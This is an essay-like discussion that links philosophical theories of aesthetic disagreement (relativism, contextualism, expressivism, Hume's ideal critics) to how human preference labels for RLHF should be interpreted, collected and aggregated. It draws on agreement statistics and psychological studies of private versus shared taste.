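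MacFarlane holds that whether a claim about taste is true depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it. Berškytė and Stevens (2022), in *Faultless disagreement without contradiction*, explain his view with Yvonne, who says that rollercoasters are fun, and Wendy, who dislikes them and thinks Yvonne's remark is false. If the speaker's taste decided the matter, Wendy would be wrong, since rollercoasters are fun by Yvonne's taste. On MacFarlane's view, Wendy is entitled to call the remark false and Yvonne to call it true. They still disagree because there is no single standpoint from which both verdicts are accurate.

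One consequence is that people whose tastes change should take back what they used to say. Marques and García-Carpintero doubt that anyone has this obligation, and it does seem a lot to ask. For example, a man who called a cartoon hilarious at eight needn't say at forty that he was wrong.

It also follows that neither woman can say that both are right. By Wendy's taste, Yvonne has said something false. Palmira, in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, argues on these grounds that relativists haven't explained how both parties could be free of every error. MacFarlane partly agrees. He advises against the phrase "faultless disagreement", and thinks nobody can coherently say "I disagree with you about that, but what you believe is true." Berškytė and Stevens reply that a bystander can say that Yvonne and Wendy disagree and that both their beliefs are true. But if the bystander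 has ever ridden a rollercoaster, she probably has a taste of her own, and by that taste one of them is wrong. Relativists can show that each side is right by its own taste, but many people hoped the theory would show more than that.

### Why argue?

The philosopher Huw Price imagined a community where two people could assert opposite things without either having to be wrong. Disagreement would give them no reason to keep talking, so they would lose the chance to exchange evidence and catch each other's errors. Price thought such a community would soon adopt the rule that somebody must be mistaken when two people disagree. The logician Gottlob Frege had earlier made a related objection, that if an opinion were true only for the person who held it, different people's opinions wouldn't contradict each other.

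Kölbel accepts Price's point for most subjects but thinks the best language would exempt a few. An exemption seems right for sardines, where further discussion would achieve little, but less plausible for films and novels. *Disputing Taste* points out that aesthetic disputes are often long, with people offering reasons and withdrawing them. If each side already knows that the other is right by her own taste, it is unclear what the reasons are for.

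Berškytė and Stevens try to solve this by combining relativism with expressivism. They agree with Frege that Yvonne and Wendy don't contradict each other. Yvonne would contradict herself if she called falafel both tasty and not tasty, but Wendy is judging by a different taste. On their theory, a word like "tasty" contributes to a claim that is true or false relative to a taste, and it also expresses a favourable attitude. When Yvonne calls falafel tasty, she commits herself to assessing the claim only from standpoints that favour falafel. When Wendy says it isn't tasty, she refuses to adopt those standpoints, though she needn't be expressing dislike. Both have said something true, but they disagree about which standpoints to judge from.

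This gives them something to argue about, since each can try to persuade the other. It doesn't explain why Yvonne should mind if Wendy doesn't change her mind. Contextualists can also use the idea. *Illocutionary Disagreement in the Aesthetic Realm* (Zeman, 2022) describes a theory by Natalia Karczewska in which a diner who calls sprouts tasty both says that they are tasty for her and praises them. The praise is a proposal, for instance that she and her companion have sprouts for dinner some time, and her companion rejects it by calling them disgusting.

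The relativist version still has one advantage. If Yvonne says a ride is fun and Wendy denies it, Yvonne may retreat to "Well, it's fun for me." On the simplest contextualist theory, she would be repeating her first claim, but she sounds as though she is making a weaker one.

### Beethoven and a nursery rhyme

Baker accepts for the sake of argument that two people can disagree faultlessly about whether Mozart was a better composer than Beethoven. But hardly anyone would call Eve faultless if she said that *Three Blind Mice* is better than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Yet if the nursery rhyme really is better by her taste, a relativist seems bound to say that she is no more mistaken than someone who prefers Mozart.

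Baker suspects that as many people prefer Justin Bieber to Beethoven as the other way round, and he doesn't think this makes them right, so a relativist can't just answer that Eve's taste is rare. The relativist might say instead that a person's standard is what she *would* like if she refined her taste. If refining it only means listening carefully for long enough, Eve might do that and still prefer the mice. Defining it as whatever leads people to Beethoven would bring back a standard that holds for everyone.

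Baker's alternative uses Hume's idea of ideal critics. An aesthetic claim is true if all the ideal critics who have a view on it accept it, false if they all reject it, and neither if they are divided. Baker also changes what counts as a mistake, so that a person is wrong only if no ideal critic shares their belief. Some ideal critics presumably prefer Mozart and others Beethoven, so either opinion is permissible, but preferring *Three Blind Mice* is a mistake because no ideal critic does. Ideal critics would differ far more widely about food, which would explain why almost any opinion about what is tasty seems acceptable.

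A drawback of Baker's view is that people may knowingly go on believing things that are not true. Baker also concedes that two people who realise their disagreement is faultless may have no rational ground for arguing, a difficulty relativists face too. He relies on confident judgments about particular works, but Hume was just as confident that Addison was far above Bunyan. Still, a relativist who wants to treat Eve's opinion as no worse than any other has to say so openly, and few would be comfortable doing that.

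### "Tasty", "beautiful" and "balanced"

Philosophers in this debate tend to switch freely between examples about food and art, such as sardines and Matisse, but the words people use for them don't all work the same way. Contextualism fits some of these words very well. When a ballerina calls a bowl of soup filling and a sumo wrestler says the same amount isn't filling, most people would see no disagreement, because each is talking about the soup's effect on his or her own stomach. Ferrari and Wright point out that calling the soup "filling" doesn't evaluate it. People may find it natural to contest "delicious" because that word does evaluate the soup.

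"Beautiful" often works like "tasty". Zeman imagines two viewers of Gaspar Noé's film *Irreversible*. One calls it beautiful because of the way the tension builds, and the other calls it hideous because of a long, unbearable scene of violence. Neither seems mistaken. But if a film critic calls the film balanced, and an untrained viewer says it isn't because that one scene overwhelms the rest, Zeman expects most people to think the critic is right. The philosopher Berit Brogaard has suggested that this is because words such as "balanced", "delicate" and "insipid" describe a work as well as evaluate it. Applying them well requires noticing how the work's parts fit together, and training helps with that.

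The line between words like "beautiful" and words like "balanced" is not sharp. Experts sometimes reach a deadlock too. The wine critics Robert Parker and Jancis Robinson, who had agreed about many wines for years, disagreed about the 2003 Château Pavie, and each accused the other of missing the obvious. Zeman thinks nobody has the authority to say which of them was wrong. He also thinks "beautiful" can behave like "balanced" when a critic and a layperson use it, so the speakers matter as well as the word.

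He himself proposes that laypeople have a social obligation to defer to critics, and that the untrained viewer is at fault for breaking it. This looks like the wrong kind of fault, because a viewer who contradicts an expert may be presumptuous, but that has no bearing on whether the film is balanced. Brogaard's explanation is better. It suggests that no single theory will suit all taste words, since the more a word describes, the more room there is for someone to be plainly wrong.

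### The views compared

Ferrari and Wright trace the appeal of relativism to three attractive assumptions: that verdicts of taste are claims that can be true or false, that opposed verdicts contradict each other, and that nothing in the world determines which is correct. Expressivists deny that the verdicts are such claims, contextualists deny the contradiction, and realists say something in the world does determine which verdict is correct. Relativists like Kölbel try to keep all three assumptions.

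| View | What Olivia conveys by "A is better than B" | Does Felicity contradict her by saying that B is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A is better than B, whoever is judging | Yes, and one of them is wrong, perhaps despite perfect reasoning |
| Contextualism | A ranks above B by Olivia's standard | No, but what they want may conflict |
| Expressivism | A preference for A, with no claim that is true or false | Not for Ayer; for Blackburn, their judgments are inconsistent |
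| Relativism (Kölbel, MacFarlane) | A is better than B, which is true by some tastes and false by others | Yes, because no single taste makes both verdicts true |
| Relativism with expressivism (Berškytė and Stevens) | The same relative claim, plus a favourable attitude to A | No, but each refuses to judge from the other's standpoint |
| Ideal critics (Baker) | A is better than B, which is true only if ideal critics agree on it | Yes, but if the critics are divided, neither verdict is true and both are permissible |

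## What a preference label could be claiming

Philosophers who argue about Olivia and Felicity can start from what the two women said, but a preference label records a choice without any words from the rater. Suppose a hundred raters compare two stories about a lighthouse keeper, and 60 choose story A, in which the keeper's lost daughter comes home, over story B, which ends when the lamp goes out. If rater 17 is one of the 60, the dataset records only that rater 17 chose A over B.

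A rater who chooses story A over story B could mean several things. She may have enjoyed A more because she likes happy endings, but think B is better written. She might also want a writing assistant to produce more stories like B, because the world already has plenty of happy endings. Her answer would then depend on whether a developer asked which story she enjoyed more, which was better or which the system should write.

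### One choice, read four ways

If Rater 17's choice is evidence of quality, then one story is better by a standard that holds for everyone, as Hume and the realists think. The developer should then hire good judges. If they disagree, some of them are wrong or the stories are about equally good. Taking the majority makes sense if each rater is right more often than not and they don't all make the same mistakes. For example, if 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, so adding inexperienced readers could make the labels worse.

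A contextualist would take the label as a report that A ranks higher by rater 17's own standard. The developer then needs people who resemble the future readers, whether or not they know much about fiction. A rater who chose B doesn't contradict her, and a majority label would replace 40 true reports with a false one. It is better to keep the whole distribution, along with a record of who chose what. A mean score would still be a fact about the group, but it might describe nobody's taste. (A relativist like Kölbel would say the two raters do contradict each other, but his practical advice would be much the same, since each label is correct only by the taste of the person who gave it.)

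This reading can overestimate how reliable raters are. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a model in which every label is a valid, noise-free judgment. But rater 17 may have clicked the wrong button or mixed up the two stories.

An expressivist would say that a label, like applause, expresses an attitude. It can be insincere or thoughtless but not false, so there are no errors for a majority to cancel out. The developer can still count which raters favored which stories, and the result is again a distribution. Which raters to hire depends on whose approval the developer wants. When raters disagree, their attitudes conflict, which matters in practice only if the two sides have to share one kind of story.

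Finally, the label could be a vote on what the system should write. Votes can settle which poems a system writes even though, as Kant argued, they can't make a poem beautiful. People sometimes vote against their own taste, as a horror fan might when choosing stories for a children's assistant. If labels are votes, the raters should be a representative sample of the people the system will affect, and disagreement among them is normal. Majority rule is the obvious way to decide, although a minority that loses every time has a fair complaint.

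### Coyne's three models

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why a developer should listen to raters at all and gives three possible answers.

In the extension model, raters apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to judge. Rater 17 is supposed to choose the story the developers would choose, and they can overrule her if they think she got it wrong. Her label is then a claim about their preference rather than her own, a meaning that the theories of taste don't cover.

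In the evidence model, raters tell developers something the developers didn't already know, either a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or what a community believes or prefers. A developer who ignored good evidence of either kind would be irrational.

In the authority model, raters have some right to decide, so their judgment gives the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees, and not just a reason to believe something, as a witness's would. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has any such right. A group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by the result. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

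The table sets out what each model implies, with his sample questions adapted to the two stories.

| Role of raters | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Which story best fits company policy? | Agreement with the developers' own labels, or between raters | One label per pair |
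| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know about fiction, which is better? | Agreement between raters | Usually one label per pair |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the public's taste | Which would most readers prefer? | Avoid both kinds of agreement | The share choosing each story |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Which kind of story should the system write? | Avoid both kinds of agreement | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

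Coyne finds all three models in use. The InstructGPT team followed the extension model: they wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences as researchers, and they counted it against applicants who agreed with the team less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in a 2022 paper, let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which suggests the evidence model. Gordon and colleagues developed a method called jury learning, which models every rater separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions. Coyne counts this as the authority model.

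Some combinations don't work. A developer can't drop raters for disagreeing with it and then claim to be bound by their independent verdict. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the developers want to follow the evidence. Evidence and authority fit together better. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because it is likely to be true and because of how the court chose the jurors. Vague instructions can also mix these claims. If the developer asks only for "helpful" answers, some raters will guess what the company wants while others consult their own views. Coyne worries most about developers who claim to defer to experts or the public but keep control themselves, because they then seem less responsible for any harm than they are.

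He recommends a separate pipeline for each quality. Experts would judge factual accuracy, the community would supply evidence about what is offensive, and a representative body would decide how to handle political controversy. He would leave style mainly to the developers, because he thinks no tone is objectively correct and a company has a right to choose its product's tone.

That is plausible for a chatbot's tone. It is less convincing for stories, because Hume and the realists would deny that the choice between A and B is only a matter of style. A company, like a magazine editor, can have the right to choose and still choose badly for its readers. The extension model does make a single reward score coherent, because all raters are trying to match the same target. But it treats raters who disagree only as poor imitators of the developer, and the score isn't meant to serve them.

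### Hume's critics as raters

Under the evidence model, a developer could reasonably hire raters for Hume's five qualities. It could test candidates for delicacy by planting small flaws in a story, much like the key in the cask in Hume's example of Sancho's kinsmen. It could also ask what they have read, hide the authors' names, require a second reading, and check that they can explain how the parts of a plot fit together.

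But the model fits Hume's view only up to a point, because he thought some differences of taste were blameless. If the two lighthouse stories are about equally good, even the best possible panel might split 60/40, and its labels would reflect the critics' ages and temperaments. The developer would then have to decide whose liking to serve, or who gets a vote, and those are questions for the other models.

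### What agreement can show

Developers often check labels with a statistic called kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Whether a high kappa is desirable depends on what the labels are for.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had 60 raters label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked one group of 20 whether they personally felt each post was hateful. These raters agreed 74% of the time, but chance would have produced about 67%, so their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.20. A second group applied detailed guidelines and had a kappa of 0.78. A third group, given a short definition without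 the guidelines, had a kappa of 0.15.

A company that wants its moderators to apply one policy should be pleased with the agreement of 0.78. But those 20 raters may just have been better at following a document, not at recognising hate. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary story about UCLA researchers who worked hard to get high agreement on how violent television programmes were, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show full of fights.

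In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) attribute the problem to confusing reliability (getting the same result again) with validity (measuring the right thing). Raters can agree because they share a mistake. Low agreement is also ambiguous, and the paper traces problems with labels to error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and the rater's identity. More training might fix an error, but it makes little sense for a difference in taste, such as a dislike of happy endings.

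So kappa suits the extension model and, with some caution, evidence about facts, because in both cases raters are trying to find the same answer. It doesn't suit a survey of preferences or a vote, where disagreement isn't a defect.

### When the minority has noticed something

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that it is a mistake to treat disagreement as noise in objective tasks and keep it only in subjective ones, because disagreement also helps people find out what is true. They call its unjustified suppression "perspectival homogenization". It can happen when developers choose raters from too narrow a group, take a majority vote, or publish only the combined labels.

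They give four reasons to value disagreement. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task, and they share it more fully when they don't assume that everyone thinks alike. Members of marginalised groups who have reflected together on how others treat them may recognise harms that outsiders miss. People who disagree have to give reasons and look for evidence. Disagreement among informed people is itself a reason for everyone to be less confident.

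Their best example is a tester who spots a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of another dataset that an attacker could combine with it. The other testers don't know about that dataset, so they outvote her. A majority would also have overruled Sancho's kinsmen and declared the wine free of both leather and iron.

Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore want raters to give reasons and, where possible, respond to one another's. They don't think every minority opinion should be kept, and they warn that hiring people from a marginalised group doesn't guarantee the insight, which comes from reflection and shared effort. Their argument is strong wherever there is something to discover, including in fiction. A reader who grew up near a lighthouse, for example, might notice that the keeper's routine is impossible. The argument is less useful when everyone has noticed the same things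 and some still prefer the happy ending. Nobody needs evidence to defend that preference, and a developer who discounts it for lack of a good argument has misunderstood it.

### Where raters are unlike critics

A rater's job differs from a critic's in several ways, and some matter much more than others.

Payment alone is little reason to doubt a rater's label. Newspapers pay critics, and Snorkel AI typically paid the legal experts it recruited for *JudgmentBench* (2026) $100 to $150 an hour. But raters who could lose their jobs for disagreeing with the developer have good reason to guess what it wants rather than give their own judgment.

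Instructions matter more because they can change what a label is about. If the guidelines favour shorter stories, rater 17 may choose A for its length even though she prefers B in every other way. No theory of taste would apply to that label. But the developer wrote the guidelines, so it can take them into account or ask raters a different question.

Forced, hurried choices are harder to deal with, because a rater usually has to pick something even without an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels therefore express no preference, and they call these responses non-attitudes. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people make up on the spot from whatever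 comes to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as the answer of someone who misread the task. They count only the remaining responses as genuine preferences.

This is a serious failure of the analogy, because philosophers ask whether Olivia's judgment is correct, and that question makes no sense if she never made one. Even a rater with real opinions may not apply them consistently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions distort a person's labels differently in different parts of a job.

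Many labels also mix different kinds of judgment. Story A might give its keeper an electric lamp in 1790, and a rater who noticed could reject it for that reason alone. A dispute that looks like a difference of taste may therefore be about a fact that only one side checked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other common cases, in which longer answers look more helpful, raters prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy right ones, or helpfulness conflicts with safety.

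Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to separate such mixtures into their parts. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including book deals, prizes and readers' votes, and compared three kinds of model. One used only checks that a program can run, another added criteria that people can state in words, and a third also learned directly from the texts. Programs and stated criteria accounted for only 61–85% of the shared preference in creative writing, humour and peer review, but at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law. This supports Coyne's advice to judge separable qualities separately, though in fiction those judgments would leave much of the shared preference unexplained. The method is less informative about taste because it combines personal preference and noise in one remainder,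 so it would not separate Rater 17's love of happy endings from her misclicks.

The most important difference between a critic and a rater is how their judgments affect other readers. A critic who dislikes story B doesn't stop anyone else from buying it. A reward model trained on raters' labels changes which stories a system writes for people who have never heard of those raters, and a 60/40 split can nearly eliminate the less popular kind. Publishers and prize juries have some of this power too, which is partly why Bourdieu's criticism of cultivated taste has force. Two readers who would have bought different books now depend on the same system, so their once harmless difference in taste becomes a conflict over what it writes. Better data can reduce the problems of haste and mixed criteria, but even if all 100 labels were blameless and accurate, the developer would still need a reason to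 give the 40 what the 60 like.

### What studies can test

If the labels are evidence of a common quality, disagreement should shrink as raters gain expertise and take more time, at least when one story is clearly better. The 60/40 split might become 90/10. If the labels report different tastes, the split should stay near 60/40 with the same people on each side, and rater 17 should choose A again next month. As with the autumn poems, researchers can't distinguish taste from noise using the overall percentage, so they have to follow individual raters.

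The prediction about expertise has some support. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare passages by trained writers with passages by AI models prompted to imitate the same authors. The trained readers agreed with each other more about writing quality (kappa of 0.41) than the other readers did (0.08). The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the others tended to prefer the AI ones.

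Hume and Bourdieu would both have expected expert judges to agree with one another more than lay judges do. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the experts often gave similar reasons for their choices, such as that a text explained too much, while lay judges praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. But the experts came from top American writing programmes, so they may have had similar teachers. They had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. Expertise and agreement went together in this study, but that doesn't show which group was right.

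Experts don't always agree, either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements in which agreement among seven experts rating the quality of arguments was at most 0.22 on alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, and reviewers of manuscripts averaged a kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies. These results count against the idea that training alone reveals a common standard, although they could also mean that the tasks were vague or the works close in merit.

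Discussion is another test, because one rater can show another what she missed. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) put online workers who disagreed into small groups to argue in two rounds of text chat. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. Groups were much less likely to agree if their members attributed the dispute to personal taste or to a fuzzy definition. This is what the taste reading predicts, but the workers named the cause after the discussion, so some may have called a dispute a matter of taste because they had failed to settle it. Overall, groups didn't agree significantly less often on the sarcasm task, though it was the more subjective one.

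Raters can also say whether they think the other side made a mistake. When the annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their differences, they found that many were not actual disagreements. Most of the rest were subjective, and the annotators accepted that the other person had read the comment in a valid way. This is close to what Kölbel expects people to think about Olivia and Felicity, though the annotators differed over how to interpret the comments, not over whether they enjoyed them.

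Repeating a choice doesn't prove that it expresses a taste. A rater who never notices the electric lamp will choose A every time, and so might someone who takes "better" to mean "easier to read". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret a question differently from others but do so consistently. A good test would tell raters what others had noticed, make sure they all understood the question the same way, and ask them again after a delay. If rater 17 still chose A, it would be hard to argue that she had made a mistake.

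These tests don't determine whether the rater should have a vote. An election result stands even if some voters would choose differently a month later, and a developer that has promised to follow its raters' decision must still keep that promise if their preferences are unstable.

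## Psychological studies: what people believe about taste and how much of it they share

Kant's theory of taste starts from the premise that anyone who calls a thing beautiful claims to judge for everybody. Researchers have since tested this premise by asking people, and others have measured how much people's tastes overlap. These are separate questions, because everyone could believe that beauty is purely personal and still find the same things beautiful.

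### Asking people who is right

In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful, such as a natural object or a work of art. The respondents then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. They could say that only one of the two was correct, that both were, or that neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here.

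Seven percent of the sample said that only one side was correct. They were treating judgments of beauty as correct or incorrect for everyone, which the researchers call intersubjective validity. Another 41% said both sides were correct, and 52% said neither was. The 7% were the least confident in their answer, at 79% on average, compared with 87% for "both" and 91% for "neither".

The "both" answers sound contextualist or relativist and the "neither" answers sound expressivist, though few respondents can have had a theory in mind. The least popular answer in every region was that one side was correct, chosen by between 4.8% (Europe) and 22.0% (South and Southeast Asia). Regions differed even more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said both sides were correct, while in South America 69% said neither was. So common sense doesn't clearly support any of Kant's opponents either.

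Philosophers are much more evenly divided. When the online index PhilPapers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, 41.0% called aesthetic value objective and 34.5% called it subjective. In the 2020 survey, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 43.5% of 1,700 philosophers accepted or leaned towards "objective" and 40.6% towards "subjective", with some endorsing both. The two surveys covered different populations, so these figures don't show a trend. The question also differs from the one about the beautiful object, since Kant denied that beauty is a property of objects but still thought judgments of beauty held for everyone.

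Cova and colleagues found that respondents with more education were less likely to say that only one side was correct, and so were those who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Both results count against versions of the idea that philosophers answer differently because they have learned more about art or think harder before they answer. People who had specialised in philosophy were more likely to say that only one side was correct, but only 17% of them did. In the 2009 survey, specialists in aesthetics were less inclined than other philosophers to call aesthetic value subjective. The researchers suspect that these specialists mistook their own view for everybody's.

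### Is the question fair?

The wording is open to two objections. First, a respondent might take "correct" to mean "justified" and say that neither person is correct because neither can give good reasons. Second, the imagined stranger says only that he does not *find* the thing beautiful, which describes his own reaction, so both people can be right.

To check, the researchers gave 214 Americans one of two stories. In one, two people looking at a distant tower disagree about whether it is round. In the other, two museum visitors disagree about whether they find a painting beautiful. Of those who read about the tower, 70% said that one person was correct and the other was not. Only 13% of those who read about the painting said so. The figure rose to 23% when another group read a version with the blunter claim "This painting is beautiful". The objections therefore explain part of the result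 but not most of it. Still, 30% of people didn't say that somebody must be wrong about the shape of a tower, which is odd and suggests that the method makes people look more relativist than they are.

*Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment* (Andow, 2021) argues that forced-choice questions overstate how many people deny that there are facts about beauty, because people who merely sense that beauty differs from ordinary facts can express this only by rejecting the answer that one side is correct. Andow described two people from different cultures who disagree about an object's beauty to 142 English speakers in Britain and the United States. When they had to pick one answer, only one participant said that one person was right and the other was not. The same participants also rated several statements about the case. The last statement was that the object either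 is or is not beautiful, whatever the two people think, and 69% disagreed, 17% agreed and the rest were neutral.

In another of his experiments, respondents considered John, who has perfect eyesight and a perfect view of a car, and who judges it beautiful or ugly. Asked whether John could be wrong, however unlikely that is, between 77% and 92% said yes, depending on the phrasing. This supports Kant less than it appears to, because people were nearly as willing to say that John could be wrong about whether the car was *pleasing*, which Kant would call a matter of private liking. The phrase "however unlikely" also makes it easy to agree that something is possible.

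Most people, then, deny that a disagreement about beauty means somebody is mistaken, though less firmly than the 7% figure suggests, and many also think a person can misjudge beauty. Their denial weakens the argument that ordinary practice supports realism about beauty. Zangwill discounts what people say about their own thinking, but Cova and colleagues reply that he then has to explain why people are so wrong about themselves, and that people may argue about art for other reasons. Someone may point out features of a painting in the hope that a friend will come to see it the same way. People may also call a taste bad because of what it reveals about someone's character. For example, they may condemn a taste for racist jokes even though such jokes can be funny.

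For preference labels, the surveys mainly show how raters are likely to understand their job. A developer who asks which of two poems is better may want a verdict that holds for everyone. Many raters don't believe such verdicts exist, but they could still give almost identical answers.

### Why each item needs two ratings

Suppose 50 people rate 100 paintings on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rating is 3.2. One rater, Ines, gives a certain painting a 6. Part of her high rating may be due to the painting, if other people like it too and it averages half a point above the rest. Part may be due to Ines, if she gives everything half a point more than other raters do. Together, these account for a rating of 4.2 and leave 1.8 points unexplained. Ines may love the painting's shade of green or have pressed the wrong key.

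As with the votes on the autumn poems, it helps to ask again. If Ines returns a week later and again gives the painting about 6, the extra 1.8 points probably reflect her taste. If she gives it a 4, they were mostly noise. Researchers repeat this comparison across thousands of ratings, using the model

rating = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + error

The item term is how much everyone likes the painting, and the rater term is how generously the person rates. The rater-by-item term is how much more or less this person likes this painting than those two terms would predict, and the error is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The researchers then estimate each term's variance, or how widely it is spread. The variance of the item term is shared taste, and the variance of the rater-by-item term is private taste. If each person rated each painting only once, the researchers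 could not separate private taste from error.

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp brought this method to the study of beauty in 2006 and summed up the result in a number called the beholder index:

beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

It excludes error, and is 0 if all repeatable differences in liking are shared and 1 if they are all private. A second version adds the rater variance to private taste, on the assumption that people who give higher ratings like everything more. The first version treats their higher ratings as a habit in using the scale. It suits preference labels better, because a rater who adds half a point to everything still prefers the same item in every pair.

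Hönekopp asked people to rate the attractiveness of the same faces twice, a week apart, and found that both shared and private taste influenced their ratings. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) reports that shared taste explained about 33% of the variance in his data. Private taste explained between 26% and 45%, depending on whether it included each rater's tendency to give high or low ratings overall.

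### Abstract paintings and faces

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same design to compare faces with abstract art. In Vienna, 95 women rated 100 little-known abstract paintings for liking and 100 photographs of men's faces for attractiveness. Each image first appeared for two seconds, to give the women a sense of the range, and later for five seconds with a scale from 1 to 7. The women rated every image again a week later. About half were told to follow their own taste, and the table gives the variances for this group.

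| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 0.460 (16%) | 1.179 (45%) |
| Rater-by-item (private taste) | 1.342 (47%) | 0.677 (26%) |
| Rater (generosity) | 0.380 (13%) | 0.260 (10%) |
| Changes between sessions | 0.051 (2%) | 0.040 (2%) |
| Error | 0.653 (23%) | 0.480 (18%) |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

For the paintings, private taste was nearly three times as large as shared taste and about twice as large as the error. If each woman had rated each painting only once, private taste and error would have formed a single remainder of about 2.0, and a researcher who called it all noise would have been wrong about two-thirds of it. On average, a woman's ratings of the paintings correlated 0.71 with her own ratings a week later, but only about 0.2 with another woman's.

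Leder and colleagues suggest that abstract pictures prompt personal associations. A Jackson Pollock painting might remind one viewer of an untidy desk and another of the disorder in their own life. Even if this explanation is wrong, their result counts against the old hope that everyone could understand abstract art.

The other half of the women had to ignore their own taste and rate how much people in general would like each image. They did this extremely well for faces, where their average ratings correlated 0.98 with those of the women who had followed their own taste. For paintings the correlation was only 0.64, and the instruction mainly added error. This counts against one of Coyne's suggestions, that developers could ask raters what the public prefers, at least for items like paintings, because the raters didn't know.

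The narrow sample consisted of heterosexual women aged 19 to 33, most of them psychology students, and none knew much about art. The researchers chose images that ranged from disliked to well liked in a pilot study. A wide range increases shared taste, so more similar paintings would probably have produced an even higher index. The study shows that private taste lasts a week, but because participants saw each image for only five seconds, it doesn't show that this taste would survive the close attention Hume expected of a critic.

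### A steady average without agreement

Researchers often support the claim that people agree about beauty with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable the average rating is. For the abstract paintings it was 0.92, which sounds like near-unanimity. A standard formula shows where it comes from. If any two raters' ratings correlate r on average, the mean of k raters has a reliability of

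reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Each group in Vienna had about 47 women. With k = 47 and r = 0.2, the formula gives 9.4 / 10.2, or about 0.92. If another 47 similar women had rated the paintings, their average ratings would have correlated about 0.92 with those of the first 47, even though any two women agreed only weakly. This is because individual differences in taste cancel out in the average, leaving the small part that the women share.

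Adding raters makes their average rating more stable, but it doesn't make them agree more. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) repeat Hönekopp's warning that a correlation of just 0.10 between raters would produce an alpha of 0.90 with 80 raters. For the same reason, a reward model trained on many labels can learn a score that hardly changes with a new batch of raters, but this stability doesn't show that the score describes any of them well.

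### How well could a perfect shared score do?

A model that captured the shared part of taste exactly would give each painting the average score it would get from an unlimited number of raters. How often would that model pick the painting that one particular person prefers?

Take two paintings at random. The model looks at the difference in their shared appeal. The person's stable preference depends on that difference plus a difference in private appeal. If both kinds of appeal follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the model's difference and the person's, written ρ (rho), is the square root of the shared fraction, which is 1 minus the beholder index. The model and the person choose the same painting whenever their two differences have the same sign. For normal distributions, the chance of this is

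chance of a match = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

For the abstract paintings, the shared fraction is 0.460 / (0.460 + 1.342), or about 0.26. That makes ρ about 0.51 and the chance of a match about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the faces, the shared fraction is 0.64, ρ is 0.80 and the chance of a match is about 79%.

These figures are ceilings for any model that gives each painting the same score for everyone and learns that score from the raters' average. Once such a model reaches 67% on abstract pictures, more labels or a larger network won't improve it, because the remaining 33% consists of preferences that differ from person to person. To predict those, the model would need information about the individual rater.

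Real choices also contain noise. If single choices are about as noisy as the Vienna ratings, the perfect shared model would match about 64% of choices between abstract paintings and 75% between faces. A person choosing again a week later would match her own earlier choice about 76% of the time for paintings and 79% for faces. The shared model would therefore predict her choices nearly as well as her own earlier answers do for faces, but 12 points less well for paintings.

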